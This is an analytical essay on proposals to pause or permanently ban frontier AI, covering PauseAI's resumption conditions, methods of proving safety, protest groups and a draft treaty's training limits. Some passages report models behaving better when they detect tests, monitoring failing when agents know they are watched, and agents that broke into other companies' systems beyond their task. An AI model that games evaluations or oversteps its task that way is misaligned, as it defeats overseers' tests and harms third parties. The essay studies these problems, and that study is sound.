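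Whether a halt is justified depends much more on the probability that AI would kill everyone. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter put the risk at about 1%. He feared that strict limits on AI would delay treatments for ageing and so lead to hundreds of millions of deaths, or even billions. Another replied that 1% of 8 billion people is 80 million, enough to justify decades of safety research. But 80 million is fewer than the deaths the first commenter feared from delay, while a 10% risk would mean 800 million expected deaths, which is within his range. His estimate is speculative, and a halt would not remove all of the risk, so this comparison can't settle whether to halt. It does show why people who agree that a date is arbitrary can disagree about whether to stop at all.

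The case for airstrikes on a nuclear power depends most of all on how likely AI is to kill everyone. Suppose a nuclear war would kill half of humanity, and a strike would reliably remove the danger from one data centre. If the data centre would kill everyone with probability p, and the strike would start the war with probability q, the strike saves lives on average only when q/2 is less than p. If p is close to 1, as Yudkowsky believes, almost any risk of war is acceptable. If p is 1%, the risk of war has to be below 2%, which would be hard to guarantee when the target has nuclear weapons.

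## What would count as proof that AI is safe enough to resume?

Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt without an end date and describe no test for ending it. PauseAI, an international protest movement that began in 2023, called in October 2024 for a pause on training any system stronger than GPT-4 until people know how to build such systems safely and "keep them under democratic control" (PauseAI, 2024). Safety alone would not be enough to end the pause, because the group considers superintelligence too powerful for any single company or country to control.

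### PauseAI's condition from 2024 to 2026

The October 2024 version covers general AI models with more than 10¹² weights, more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training computation, or capabilities likely to exceed GPT-4's. In February 2025, PauseAI (2025) called for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems". It kept the first two limits but replaced the GPT-4 comparison with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. GPT-4 had scored about 86%, so the third limit barely changed.

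A fixed limit covers more models every year, because better methods let smaller models reach the same score. PauseAI's *FAQ* says that almost all existing AI would remain legal. That is true of image classifiers and other narrow systems, but developers would now need permission to train many chatbots that are well behind the frontier.

By April 2026, PauseAI (2026) had added a veto that would let a large enough coalition of countries block the deployment of a superhuman AI system even if it was safe, for example because they objected to its instructions or values.

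PauseAI's wording of the safety requirement varies more than its limits do. The 2024 and 2025 versions would let developers train a powerful general model only if someone can guarantee its safety. The FAQ calls for "provably safe AI". *Pausing AI Development Might Go Wrong. How to Mitigate the Risks?* calls for "a broad consensus" that people know how to develop frontier AI safely. In a charter of March 2026, PauseAI (2026) calls for a pause until "binding international safety standards are in place". Two of PauseAI's leaders, da Rui and Fournes, write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that humanity should not build superintelligence "until or unless" people know how to keep it safe and under control.

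Some of these conditions are harder to meet than others. A guarantee may be impossible, whereas governments could adopt binding standards without learning anything new about AI. A legislature that wanted to enact PauseAI's condition would have to decide what evidence to accept, such as a mathematical proof, a safety case, a risk below a set threshold, or agreement among experts.

### Mathematical proof

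A mathematical proof would cover every situation in its scope, including those that nobody thought to test. Someone first has to write a specification, an exact statement of what the system must do. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from banking software: for every ledger and every new account number, creating the account sets its balance to zero. A small program called a proof checker can then confirm each step of a proof that the code meets the specification.

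Companies already prove that some of their software meets its specifications. Amazon has verified the logic that controls access to its cloud services, and Intel has verified encryption libraries, according to *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026). AI agents can now do much of this work. Ye and colleagues asked agents to write the code for 43 software projects and prove that it met every specification. In August 2026 the best agent completed 27 of the projects, but no agent proved any of the specifications in the hardest ones.

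This is impressive, but it concerns ordinary programs, where people can say what each part should do. A frontier model consists of billions of weights that nobody wrote by hand, and there is no agreed way to express "do not harm people" in mathematics. Specifications can also be wrong, in which case a proof guarantees the wrong thing. While preparing their test, Ye and colleagues found several errors in the specifications and sample code that their own reviewers had missed.

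Even a good specification may depend on facts that change. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve how a molecule binds to a protein. The work is harmless until a new pathogen emerges that relies on a similar binding process. The same help could then be dangerous, and no proof about the model's weights could have ruled that out.

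The British government's research agency, ARIA, set up a programme on safeguarded AI to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check other AI agents. ARIA promised numerical guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. By May 2026 the programme's director, Ammann, thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely (*Safeguarded AI*). ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan for the machine-learning part and moved the money to tools for verifying software and other things that AI produces. Ammann also warns that a full proof may not be achievable even for a neural network that only has to keep a power grid stable. The programme is looking instead at certificates, which are compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check.

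Some of the obstacles are permanent. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads a program's code and must decide whether the program will ever take a forbidden action, such as opening a safe. Adding the instruction "when you finish, open the safe" to any program creates a new program that is harmless only if the original runs forever. A method that could certify every harmless program could therefore identify every program that never stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do this. Watching a program run will eventually reveal any violation, but a thousand steps without one do not show that the next step will be harmless.

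A time limit makes the question answerable, but Pérez-Acle proves that the checker then has to run some programs for nearly the whole period. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) similarly distinguishes questions that no procedure can settle in every case from questions that a procedure could settle only with an impractical amount of computation.

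### A safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The developer writes it and an assessor looks for gaps. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and explains that engineers keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system. Approval is never final, because a new use or an unexpected accident can reopen the argument.

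For a frontier model, the main claim might be that staff can use it inside the company without a catastrophe. The developer could argue that the model can't cause one, or that safeguards would stop it from doing so. The argument from inability gets weaker as models become more capable, so it is of little use for ending a pause on the most capable models. The argument from safeguards depends on monitoring, and Großmann cites research from 2026 in which monitoring became less reliable when agents knew they were being observed.

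Much of the published work on AI safety cases shows how to write one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites "a sketch" of a case based on control, "an example" of a case about misuse, and a "template" for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. These documents show assessors what to ask for, but they do not establish that a developer could give good answers for a system more capable than today's.

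Another difficulty is that PauseAI wants the evidence before training, when there is no model to test. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, similarly asks developers of advanced systems for a quantitative case that would convince the scientific community that their "system design is safe". Engineers can predict much of a reactor's behaviour from its design, but much less of a language model's, because most of that behaviour comes from training.

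### A limit on risk, and the rule of three

A regulator could instead accept a small risk and set a maximum for it. Developers would then have to show that their system stayed below the maximum, most obviously by running it many times and counting the failures.

Suppose the regulator wants 95% confidence that a model fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 trials. If the trials are independent and each has a chance p of failure, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that fails in 1 in 10,000 trials therefore has just under a 5% chance (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰) of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure, so 30,000 clean trials would give the regulator the confidence it wants. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because 95% confidence takes about 3/p clean trials. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total to reach the same conclusion.

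A large company could easily run the 30,000 trials needed to test for a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, but that limit is lax for a popular model. A model given 100 million tasks a day could fail almost 10,000 times a day and still meet it. A limit of 1 in a billion would require about 3 billion trials without a failure, and the company might have to repeat them after each round of further training.

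Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Confirming that rate through test flights alone could take three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft, so manufacturers calculate most of the risk from the failure rates of parts and the number of backups. Nobody can do this calculation for a frontier model, because its weights are not parts with known failure rates.

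The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If a tester rewords the same question 30,000 times, the answers are not independent and provide little evidence about other questions. Users who want to misuse a model will search for the rare request that gets past its safeguards rather than pick requests at random. After one of them finds it, thousands of others can copy it.

Disguised failures are worse, because the model behaves differently when it detects a test. If a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it detects a test, and it detects 99.9% of tests, only about 30 of 30,000 trials would be informative. The chance that the model behaves well in all 30 is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. The tester would probably see a perfect record and conclude that the model fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, when the true rate is a hundred times higher.

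Experiments have already shown part of this problem. Großmann describes a 2026 study in which researchers trained models on texts about how safety evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety tests, which suggests that awareness of testing can make a model look safer than it is. The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies' systems in July 2026 were easier to study because they didn't hide their reasoning. One wrote that the attack was outside its intended task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it."

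Finally, testers cannot safely test for the worst failures. They can check whether a model copies itself out of a sealed test environment, but they cannot give it control of a real army to see whether it hands that control back. So tests can show that a model is dangerous, and a long clean record can rule out frequent, undisguised failures in familiar conditions. For rare or disguised failures, the regulator also needs a reason to believe that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. That reason would have to come from understanding the model's inner workings, or from safeguards that hold even if the model is hostile.

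### Agreement among experts

PauseAI's condition of "broad consensus" would let experts weigh every kind of evidence, including evidence that doesn't fit a formula. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence contains a similar condition.

PauseAI collected experts' estimates of how likely superintelligence is to cause a very bad outcome such as human extinction, and the estimates varied widely. AI safety researchers gave answers from 2% to 97%, with an average of 30%, while the median among AI researchers in general was 5%. PauseAI points out that both groups may be biased, since people who fear AI are more likely to work on safety and people who expect it to be beneficial are more likely to build it. The estimates do not concern any particular system. Researchers who disagree about superintelligence might still agree that a specific model was safe, but they would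 need much better evidence than they have now.

A consensus condition also needs rules about who counts as an expert and how many of them may dissent. If one dissenter can block a restart, the pause may never end, but if a bare majority is enough, companies could influence the result through the researchers they employ. Experts can also agree and be wrong, so their agreement is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. IDAIS suggests what is probably the most sensible version, in which experts judge a safety case instead of voting on a general question.

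### Is it a permanent ban in disguise?

Critics object that nobody can prove advanced AI safe, so a ban "until proven safe" would never end. Dean Ball made a similar objection to the 2025 statement.

PauseAI partly accepts the objection. It wrote in 2024 that the alignment problem, making AI systems do what people intend, may be unsolvable, and that if so, nobody should ever train such systems. Großmann thinks the problem can't be solved in any final sense, and criticises MIRI for wanting to stop AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". On Großmann's view, values differ between people and change over time, AI itself changes them, and well-behaved systems can still do damage together. Safety would then be a continuing task, like public health, and a condition that requires finishing it would never be met.

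The objection succeeds against a demand for guaranteed safety in all circumstances, but it is weaker against anything less. The impossibility theorems show that no method can recognise every safe program, but a regulator doesn't need one that can. It could approve only systems built to be easy to check, even if that meant rejecting many safe ones. Pérez-Acle describes a gatekeeper that works roughly like this, and reports that hard cases were not typical among 2.2 million random programs and came mainly from programs designed to defeat the checker. Großmann also accepts that developers can solve narrow, well-specified alignment problems under restricted conditions. No one yet has a way to build a frontier model that is easy to check, but no theorem shows that this is impossible.

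Past pauses on other technologies have led both to resumption and to permanent closure. In 1974 biologists suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year they met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, though nobody had proved it safe, under containment rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors for what was meant to be three months, and those reactors never restarted. The biologists' pause was easier to end because they could meet its condition by taking precautions, while Germany's decision depended more on politics than on any technical test.

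Even without a strict standard of proof, a pause could last a very long time. *We're not ready*, an essay whose author would pause now if the decision were theirs alone, argues that adequate protection needs breakthroughs in alignment whose timing nobody can predict, and that even decades might not be enough. Supporters of a pause on the strongest models should be prepared for this. PauseAI's charter says the group is "not asking for AI development to stop permanently", but the group can't guarantee that its condition for resuming will ever be met.

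### Should developers carry the burden of proof?

Supporters reply that the difficulty of proving safety is the developers' problem, and that the public has no duty to let them build superintelligence if they can't show it is safe. A drug company must show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, and a reactor's owner needs a licence before running it. Stuart Russell made a version of this argument when he signed the 2025 statement, describing it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

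There is a good argument that developers should provide the evidence, because they know most about their own systems and profit from them, and the people who would bear the worst losses have not agreed to the risk. If outsiders had to prove danger first, they would have to do so without the developers' data, possibly after the damage was done.

But a burden of proof also needs a standard, and drug regulators require that a drug's benefits outweigh its harms, not that it be harmless. They approve some cancer drugs with severe side effects on this basis. If 3,000 patients take a drug in a trial and none has a certain side effect, the rule of three implies only that the effect probably occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. Rarer effects may appear after the drug goes on sale, so regulators keep monitoring it and sometimes withdraw it. The same standard for AI would allow a good deal of risk.

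The comparison with drug regulation also fails where the worst outcome is extinction. Regulators can tolerate uncertainty about a drug because they can withdraw it after some patients are harmed, but they may have no such chance with an AI system that escapes human control. They therefore have reason to demand more from AI developers than from drug companies, but the success of drug regulation does not show that AI developers could meet that higher standard. Safe and effective medicines already existed when governments began to require trials, whereas nobody has yet shown that a superintelligence can be safe.

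Refusing approval can also do harm, since patients may die while a useful drug waits. A fair rule would therefore require more evidence when more is at stake. The Future of Life Institute included this idea in its 2023 letter. IDAIS wants only limited testing for models below certain warning thresholds and much stronger assurance above them. A slightly better coding assistant might need a modest safety case, while a system that could outwit its supervisors would need evidence that nobody can currently provide. The second requirement would act as a ban until a developer produced that evidence, and its supporters should say so openly.

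### Can people learn to make AI safe while training is stopped?

If nobody may train stronger models, researchers can't test their safety methods on them. Critics of a pause see it as self-defeating because it would block the research that is supposed to end it.

PauseAI answers that a regulator could approve certain training runs, which would let researchers learn from larger systems "if we can assure their safety". This is somewhat circular, because researchers need the larger systems to learn how to assure their safety. A regulator could avoid the problem by allowing a model slightly more capable than the last one, inside a sealed facility, and waiting for the results before approving another. This works if danger grows gradually and researchers learn enough from each model about the next. If a dangerous ability can appear suddenly, as Yudkowsky fears, even a small increase in capability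 could be too dangerous.

Much research needs no new frontier model. Researchers can study why existing models behave differently in tests, try to read their weights, build better monitors, and use today's agents to prove that important software is secure. They have more to work with than they would have had in 2023, when GPT-4 was the strongest model. But they would still have to guess whether a method that works on 2026 models would work on a much stronger one.

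The guess becomes harder as the pause gets longer, because better chips would add to the compute overhang that worried critics of the 2023 letter. PauseAI quotes Nora Belrose's estimate that the computing power available for a given price doubles every two and a half years, a 16-fold increase in ten years and a 256-fold increase in twenty. PauseAI would also pause relevant hardware improvements and would not allow a restart until people knew how to build safe AI with the better chips. Gradually raising the permitted amount of computation would also help.

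PauseAI supports pausing "relevant algorithmic and runtime improvements", which could hinder safety research, depending on what counts as relevant. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide a model's training, partly to make AI follow human intentions. It also turned language models into products that millions of people wanted to use. A regulator would have to decide whether to allow the next method of this kind before anyone knew which effect would be larger.

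If safety research stalls, PauseAI suggests using other technologies to increase human intelligence, much as Yudkowsky and Soares propose. That might produce better researchers, but they would still eventually have to train a more capable model to find out whether they were right.

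## Which activists want a pause and which want a permanent end?

PauseAI would let developers train stronger models again if they met its conditions. Stop AI, which former PauseAI members started in 2024, wants governments to ban such models permanently and holds that no evidence could justify lifting the ban. The two groups also disagree about whether protesters should break the law.

### PauseAI and PauseAI US

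Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. The Future of Life Institute's letter inspired the group's name, and the institute is now its largest single funder, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

PauseAI wants a pause until AI is safe and under democratic control. It seeks a treaty among all UN member states to establish the pause, but it thinks individual countries, above all the United States, should act now. It also supports measures that would only slow development, such as a ban on training with copyrighted material. The group lobbies politicians and holds legal demonstrations, including one in London that PauseAI says drew 300 people. Its code of conduct forbids violence and requires members to obey the law, according to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026).

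Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, leads PauseAI US, a separate organisation that also works within the law. In April 2026 she was preparing a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress, which she described to Goldman as "democratic change through democratic means".

PauseAI withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leaders in 2026, in a dispute about how to treat people at AI companies, not about how long a pause should last. In an email to supporters, which one of them posted on LessWrong as *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, PauseAI condemned attacks on the character of people who work on AI and added, "The problem is their actions." Elmore has written that it is wrong to work for the AI companies or to defend them. Some commenters found it reasonable to judge the character of people who knowingly endanger everyone, while others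 thought this drove away allies.

### What Stop AI would ban

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI and started Stop AI in San Francisco. In an undated proposal, Stop AI asks governments to "permanently ban the development of smarter-than-human AI". Its detailed demands go much further than that. It wants governments to:

- destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4;
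- disband companies that exist only to build such models;
- limit the training of any neural network to 10¹² FLOP;
- ban AI-generated text, images, audio and video;
- let the members of a profession vote to keep an AI tool out of their work;
- create a federal agency whose staff "must believe the AI Control Problem is impossible to solve".

Stop AI's limit of 10¹² FLOP is ten trillion times lower than PauseAI's 10²⁵. By the usual rule of thumb, it would let a developer train a model with 400,000 weights on about 400,000 fragments of data. That is far too little for a chatbot, and the limit would also rule out most of the narrow tools that PauseAI wants to protect, such as systems that look for cancer in medical images. Stop AI justifies the figure by comparing it with IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, but the group seems to have confused Watson's speed in operations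 per second with the total number of operations used in training.

Stop AI would prefer to phase out the larger systems gradually so that infrastructure does not collapse. But if it had to choose, it would act fast, because "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction".

By January 2026, Stop AI had a simpler public demand. On its Bluesky profile, it called for "a permanent global ban on the development of artificial super intelligence". That ban alone could leave today's chatbots running. It is unclear whether the group has dropped its other demands.

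### Two separate disagreements

Stop AI's founders left PauseAI over tactics. Elmore told Goldman "I kicked them out" and said they had wanted illegal civil disobedience. In a statement quoted in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, PauseAI likewise said its leaders did not allow "illegal direct actions". Neither account mentions a dispute over whether a pause should ever end.

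A campaigner's goal does not determine their tactics. Someone could block a company's doors to demand a six-month pause, or lobby politely for a permanent ban. The organisers of a planned march in Washington want a treaty to ban superintelligence, and a march is normally a lawful way to ask for one. Their page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, is on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It repeats the book's warning about current techniques, which leaves room for superintelligence built in some other way.

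PauseAI and Stop AI have more similar goals than their names suggest. PauseAI would make its pause permanent if alignment proved unsolvable. Stop AI believes alignment is unsolvable and would hire only regulators who agree, so those regulators would be unlikely to lift the ban, whatever researchers discovered.

Stop AI's plan for winning the ban relies on a study of protest movements, which found that peaceful campaigns usually overthrew tyrannical governments once 3.5% of the population took part. In the United States, that would be about 12 million people. The group would start there and then support peaceful resistance in China and Russia. But the study is about overthrowing governments, so it is weak evidence of how many people it takes to get one technology banned, let alone in several countries.

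Stop AI began with blockades. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), one of its organisers announced a sit-in at OpenAI's entrance gate for October 21, 2024, and wrote that the group refused to work with anyone who was not peaceful. In February 2025 police arrested three protesters, including Reichstadter, after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. In November 2025 an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage at an event and served Sam Altman with a subpoena to appear at the protesters' trial. Stop AI wanted a jury of ordinary people to consider whether AI threatens humanity.

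Both groups reject violence. Stop AI expelled Kirchner in November 2025 after its new leader, Matthew Hall, accused Kirchner of hitting him during an argument and giving up on non-violence. Kirchner then disappeared, and Goldman reported in April 2026 that he was still missing, so only one side of the story is public. The man accused of attacking Altman's home that month had posted in both groups' online forums. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Stop AI added that he had asked whether talk of violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told it would.

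### Hunger strikes and protests

On September 1, 2025, Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. According to Morgan, he had left Stop AI the month before amid internal disputes, but the group says it removed him. He called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to "immediately stop their reckless actions" and repair the harm already done. His chalkboard read "Stop the Race to General Intelligence!" He named no condition under which the company could start again.

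A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's headquarters in London. Transformer reported three hunger strikers that month. Reichstadter, who took vitamins and electrolytes, stopped after 30 days. Neither company responded.

Trazzi later spoke for a San Francisco march, probably held in March 2026, that asked for much less. About 200 people took part, according to Coinlive's *San Francisco Streets Become A Stage For AI Opposition*. The campaign, Stop the AI Race, demands that the chief executive of every major lab "publicly commit to pausing frontier model development" if every other major lab "credibly does the same". The novelist Robin Sloan quotes this demand in *Stop AI march*. He would not have joined a general protest against AI, but he came because companies could conceivably meet the demand.

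A company risks little by making such a promise, since it has to stop only if its rivals stop too. "Does the same" could mean making the same promise, in which case the pause begins as soon as the last major lab signs. It could also mean actually pausing, in which case every lab can sign and then wait for the others to go first. Under either reading, a single refusal frees the other labs from having to pause, so a company could sign while expecting a rival to refuse. The demand also includes no condition for ending the pause, so the labs would have to agree on one later.

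On July 11, 2026, hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind with banners reading "Stop the AI Race" and "Pause AI" (Hunter, *Photos*, 2026). On August 10, police in Washington arrested 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's office there for two hours (Wilkins, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, 2026).

Climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national labour unions launched Irreplaceable in August 2026. On October 20 it held the most widespread protest, a walkout in 50 US cities and college campuses. Only about two dozen people came to OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). The protesters wanted a pause on AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules.

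Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* calls to "Freeze AI Now" and says the people should determine AI's future, "not big tech CEOs". It cites lost jobs, surveillance and climate damage as well as the risk of extinction. This freeze would probably be easier to end than PauseAI's pause, because Congress could pass rules on jobs and data centres before anyone knows how to make superintelligence safe. Irreplaceable's partners include Stop the AI Race and the union National Nurses United. Its model is the nuclear freeze campaign, which brought a million people to New York's Central Park in June 1982.

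More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on November 19, the day its shares began trading. Some called on AI companies to ban recursive self-improvement, a narrower demand than a halt to all frontier training, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Pho (2026) reports in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* that Stop AI took part and that police arrested four people blocking the front doors, including Reichstadter.

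These protests drew far fewer people than the 12 million in Stop AI's plan. The protesters also had different goals, so it is hard to tell from a head count how many wanted a permanent ban.

### Could anyone control a far more capable system?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people can never fully control an AI much more capable than themselves. In one of his examples, a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys literally stops in the middle of the motorway. A more intelligent car might wait for a safe place, or guess that the passenger needs a toilet and drive to a rest area. A car that acts on its own view of what is good for the passenger might go to a gym instead. The passenger has the most control over the first car, which is also the most dangerous, and loses control as the car gets better at looking after them.

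This trade-off is real, but it does not show that every highly capable system would be dangerous. A passenger still has the control that matters when a taxi driver waits for a safe place to stop. Yampolskiy argues more convincingly that people cannot fully predict or check the decisions of a system that understands more than they do, and that such a system would have to stay safe for as long as it exists.

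Stop AI (2025) argued in a July press release that no experiment can show that an AI smarter than humanity will "stay safe forever", and that people should therefore never build one. Over a long enough time, any constant yearly risk, however small, makes a catastrophe almost certain. If a superintelligence had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of avoiding one would be about 90% over a century but only 37% over a thousand years.

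The result is different if the risk falls over time. If it is 1% in the first decade and halves each decade after that, the total never exceeds 2%. People might reduce the risk this way by learning from experience, if they survive the early mistakes. No experiment can show that any technology will be safe forever, so this argument alone would forbid far too much. It needs the further claim that a failure would be fatal and that nobody could switch the system off.

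A sound mathematical proof covering the system's whole life would answer this argument, but Yampolskiy and Stop AI think no such proof can exist. Some supporters of a pause would be satisfied by a good safety case or a long record of clean tests, but Yampolskiy and Stop AI would not.

### Who agreed to the risk?

It may be wrong to impose even a small risk on people who have not agreed to it. Stop AI accuses OpenAI of "knowingly risking everyone's lives". It cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers as evidence of a 19% chance that AGI causes human extinction. That figure appears to be an average, which a few very high answers can raise. But the objection does not depend on the exact number, because few people would accept even a 1% chance of death from a stranger's experiment.

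A proof that the risk was zero would remove this objection, but if the risk was merely small, people would still not have consented to it. Unanimous consent is impossible, however, for any decision that affects the whole world, including a decision to ban AI and give up the medicines it might discover. The argument is therefore a better case for a public decision than for a permanent ban. Democratic control, which PauseAI demands, would partly meet the objection. Stuart Russell, in a remark Morgan quotes, accuses governments of letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", but he does not call for abolition.

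### Would people still have a purpose?

Stop AI's third reason is that it believes human thought "should always remain at the forefront of intelligence" and expects AGI to take most jobs and leave many people who enjoyed their work without a purpose. Proof that AGI was safe would not resolve this objection and might speed up the job losses, because employers would be more willing to replace people with a system they could trust.

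Governments could replace lost wages, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but purpose is harder to replace. Chess players still enjoy the game even though computers have beaten the best of them since the 1990s, but a nurse or an engineer may care about being needed as well as having something to do. The loss of purpose is probably the best argument for abolition in the strict sense, because it would hold even if researchers solved every technical problem. It is also the argument people disagree about most, since many dislike their jobs and would be glad to stop.

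The argument doesn't clearly justify a permanent ban, though. If the worry is that machines will displace people against their will, the vote that Stop AI wants to give each profession would address it more directly. Later generations might also want different things from work, and a ban meant to last forever would deny them that choice.

### The case for leaving the door open

PauseAI's leaders see the pause as a way to prevent catastrophe, and say they would back a better way if one appeared. They want a single clear demand that can attract many people, and don't want the movement to turn against AI in general. They have some reason to put wide support first, since at a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February 2026, a member of the European Parliament agreed with the group but said she needed more public backing.

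Sloan's decision to march suggests that a limited demand can win over people whom a general protest against AI would put off. But a condition can also reduce support, as Dean Ball's objection to "until proven safe" showed. The polls do not show whether people would prefer a temporary stop or a permanent one. PauseAI cites 64% to 69% support for a pause among Americans, and Stop AI cites a similar figure from a 2023 poll, in which 63% wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence.

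Radical groups may help moderate ones by making the moderates' demands look reasonable. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of PauseAI's split wrote that scholars of social movements broadly agree this happens, but admitted to not having studied the research. Radical groups could also hurt moderate ones if the public blames every group for one group's blockades.

The other reply is that safe advanced AI might help to cure diseases or slow climate change, and a permanent ban would give up those benefits even if the dangers turned out to be solvable. Stop AI answers that the benefits cannot justify building something without proof that it will stay safe forever. A pause could end too early because regulators wrongly believed that a system was safe, and if Yudkowsky is right about the danger, nobody would survive to correct the mistake. A permanent ban avoids that risk for as long as it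 holds, but it could leave people dying of diseases that a safe AI would have cured. Later governments could repeal the ban, but that would not help the people who had already died.

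## What would the draft treaties forbid?

Protesters who want a pause or a ban rarely explain how an inspector could tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote rules for making that distinction in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty of fifteen articles with commentary. They call the treaty's numbers best guesses that need further study.

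Members would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test a system against that definition, so most of the articles restrict the large training runs, AI chips and better methods that a developer would need to build superintelligence. The coalition would treat anyone who exceeded the training limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, whatever their purpose.

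### A coalition led by the United States and China

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, which would have to agree on every decision. A separate technical body would coordinate inspections and propose rule changes, which either country could veto. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

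Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues therefore want nearly every country to join. As an incentive, only members could own large clusters of AI chips or the factories that make them. Taiwan, where most AI chips come from, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

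In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher compared this with a plan for American companies to race ahead of China. He thought such a lead would leave only a couple of months to solve all the safety problems.

### Limits on training

The rules for a training run depend on its size:

- Up to 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without a report or permission.
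- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval in advance and has to accept monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- Post-training is illegal above 10²³ FLOP.

To get approval, a developer would hand over all the training code and data, with an estimate of the total computation. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the facility and agree in writing before training began. The code could use only techniques on a whitelist. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training, and could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

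Several models near the frontier in August 2025 would have exceeded the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, whose weights anyone can download. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because developers would probably find better methods before any treaty took effect. They compare the limit to a 1922 naval treaty under which the United States and other powers scrapped dozens of warships.

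Governments could not easily scrap existing AI models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of these were free to download. The agreement would let people keep using them, but its lower limit on post-training is meant to stop anyone from making them much more capable.

### Three training runs

The rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight for each fragment of text shows how the limits would work.

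Suppose a university group trains a model with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens. That takes 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰), or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1% of the amount that must be reported. The group could train the model without telling anyone. But if it was testing a method that might greatly reduce the cost of training general-purpose AI, the ban on research could apply even to a run this small.

Training a model with 7 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. A company planning this run would have to submit its code and data and wait for both inspectors to approve the run, and it could not use a training method that was missing from the whitelist. Doubling the data would raise the total to about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which the inspectors could still approve. They could not approve that much post-training on an existing model. The stricter limit on post-training makes sense if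 the existing model is already far more capable than anything the company could train from scratch within the limits.

Training a model with 200 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twelve times the maximum. The technical body may allow larger runs for purposes such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests, but a new general-purpose chatbot would probably not qualify. Frontier developers could still sell access to their existing models.

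### Where are the chips?

Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips.

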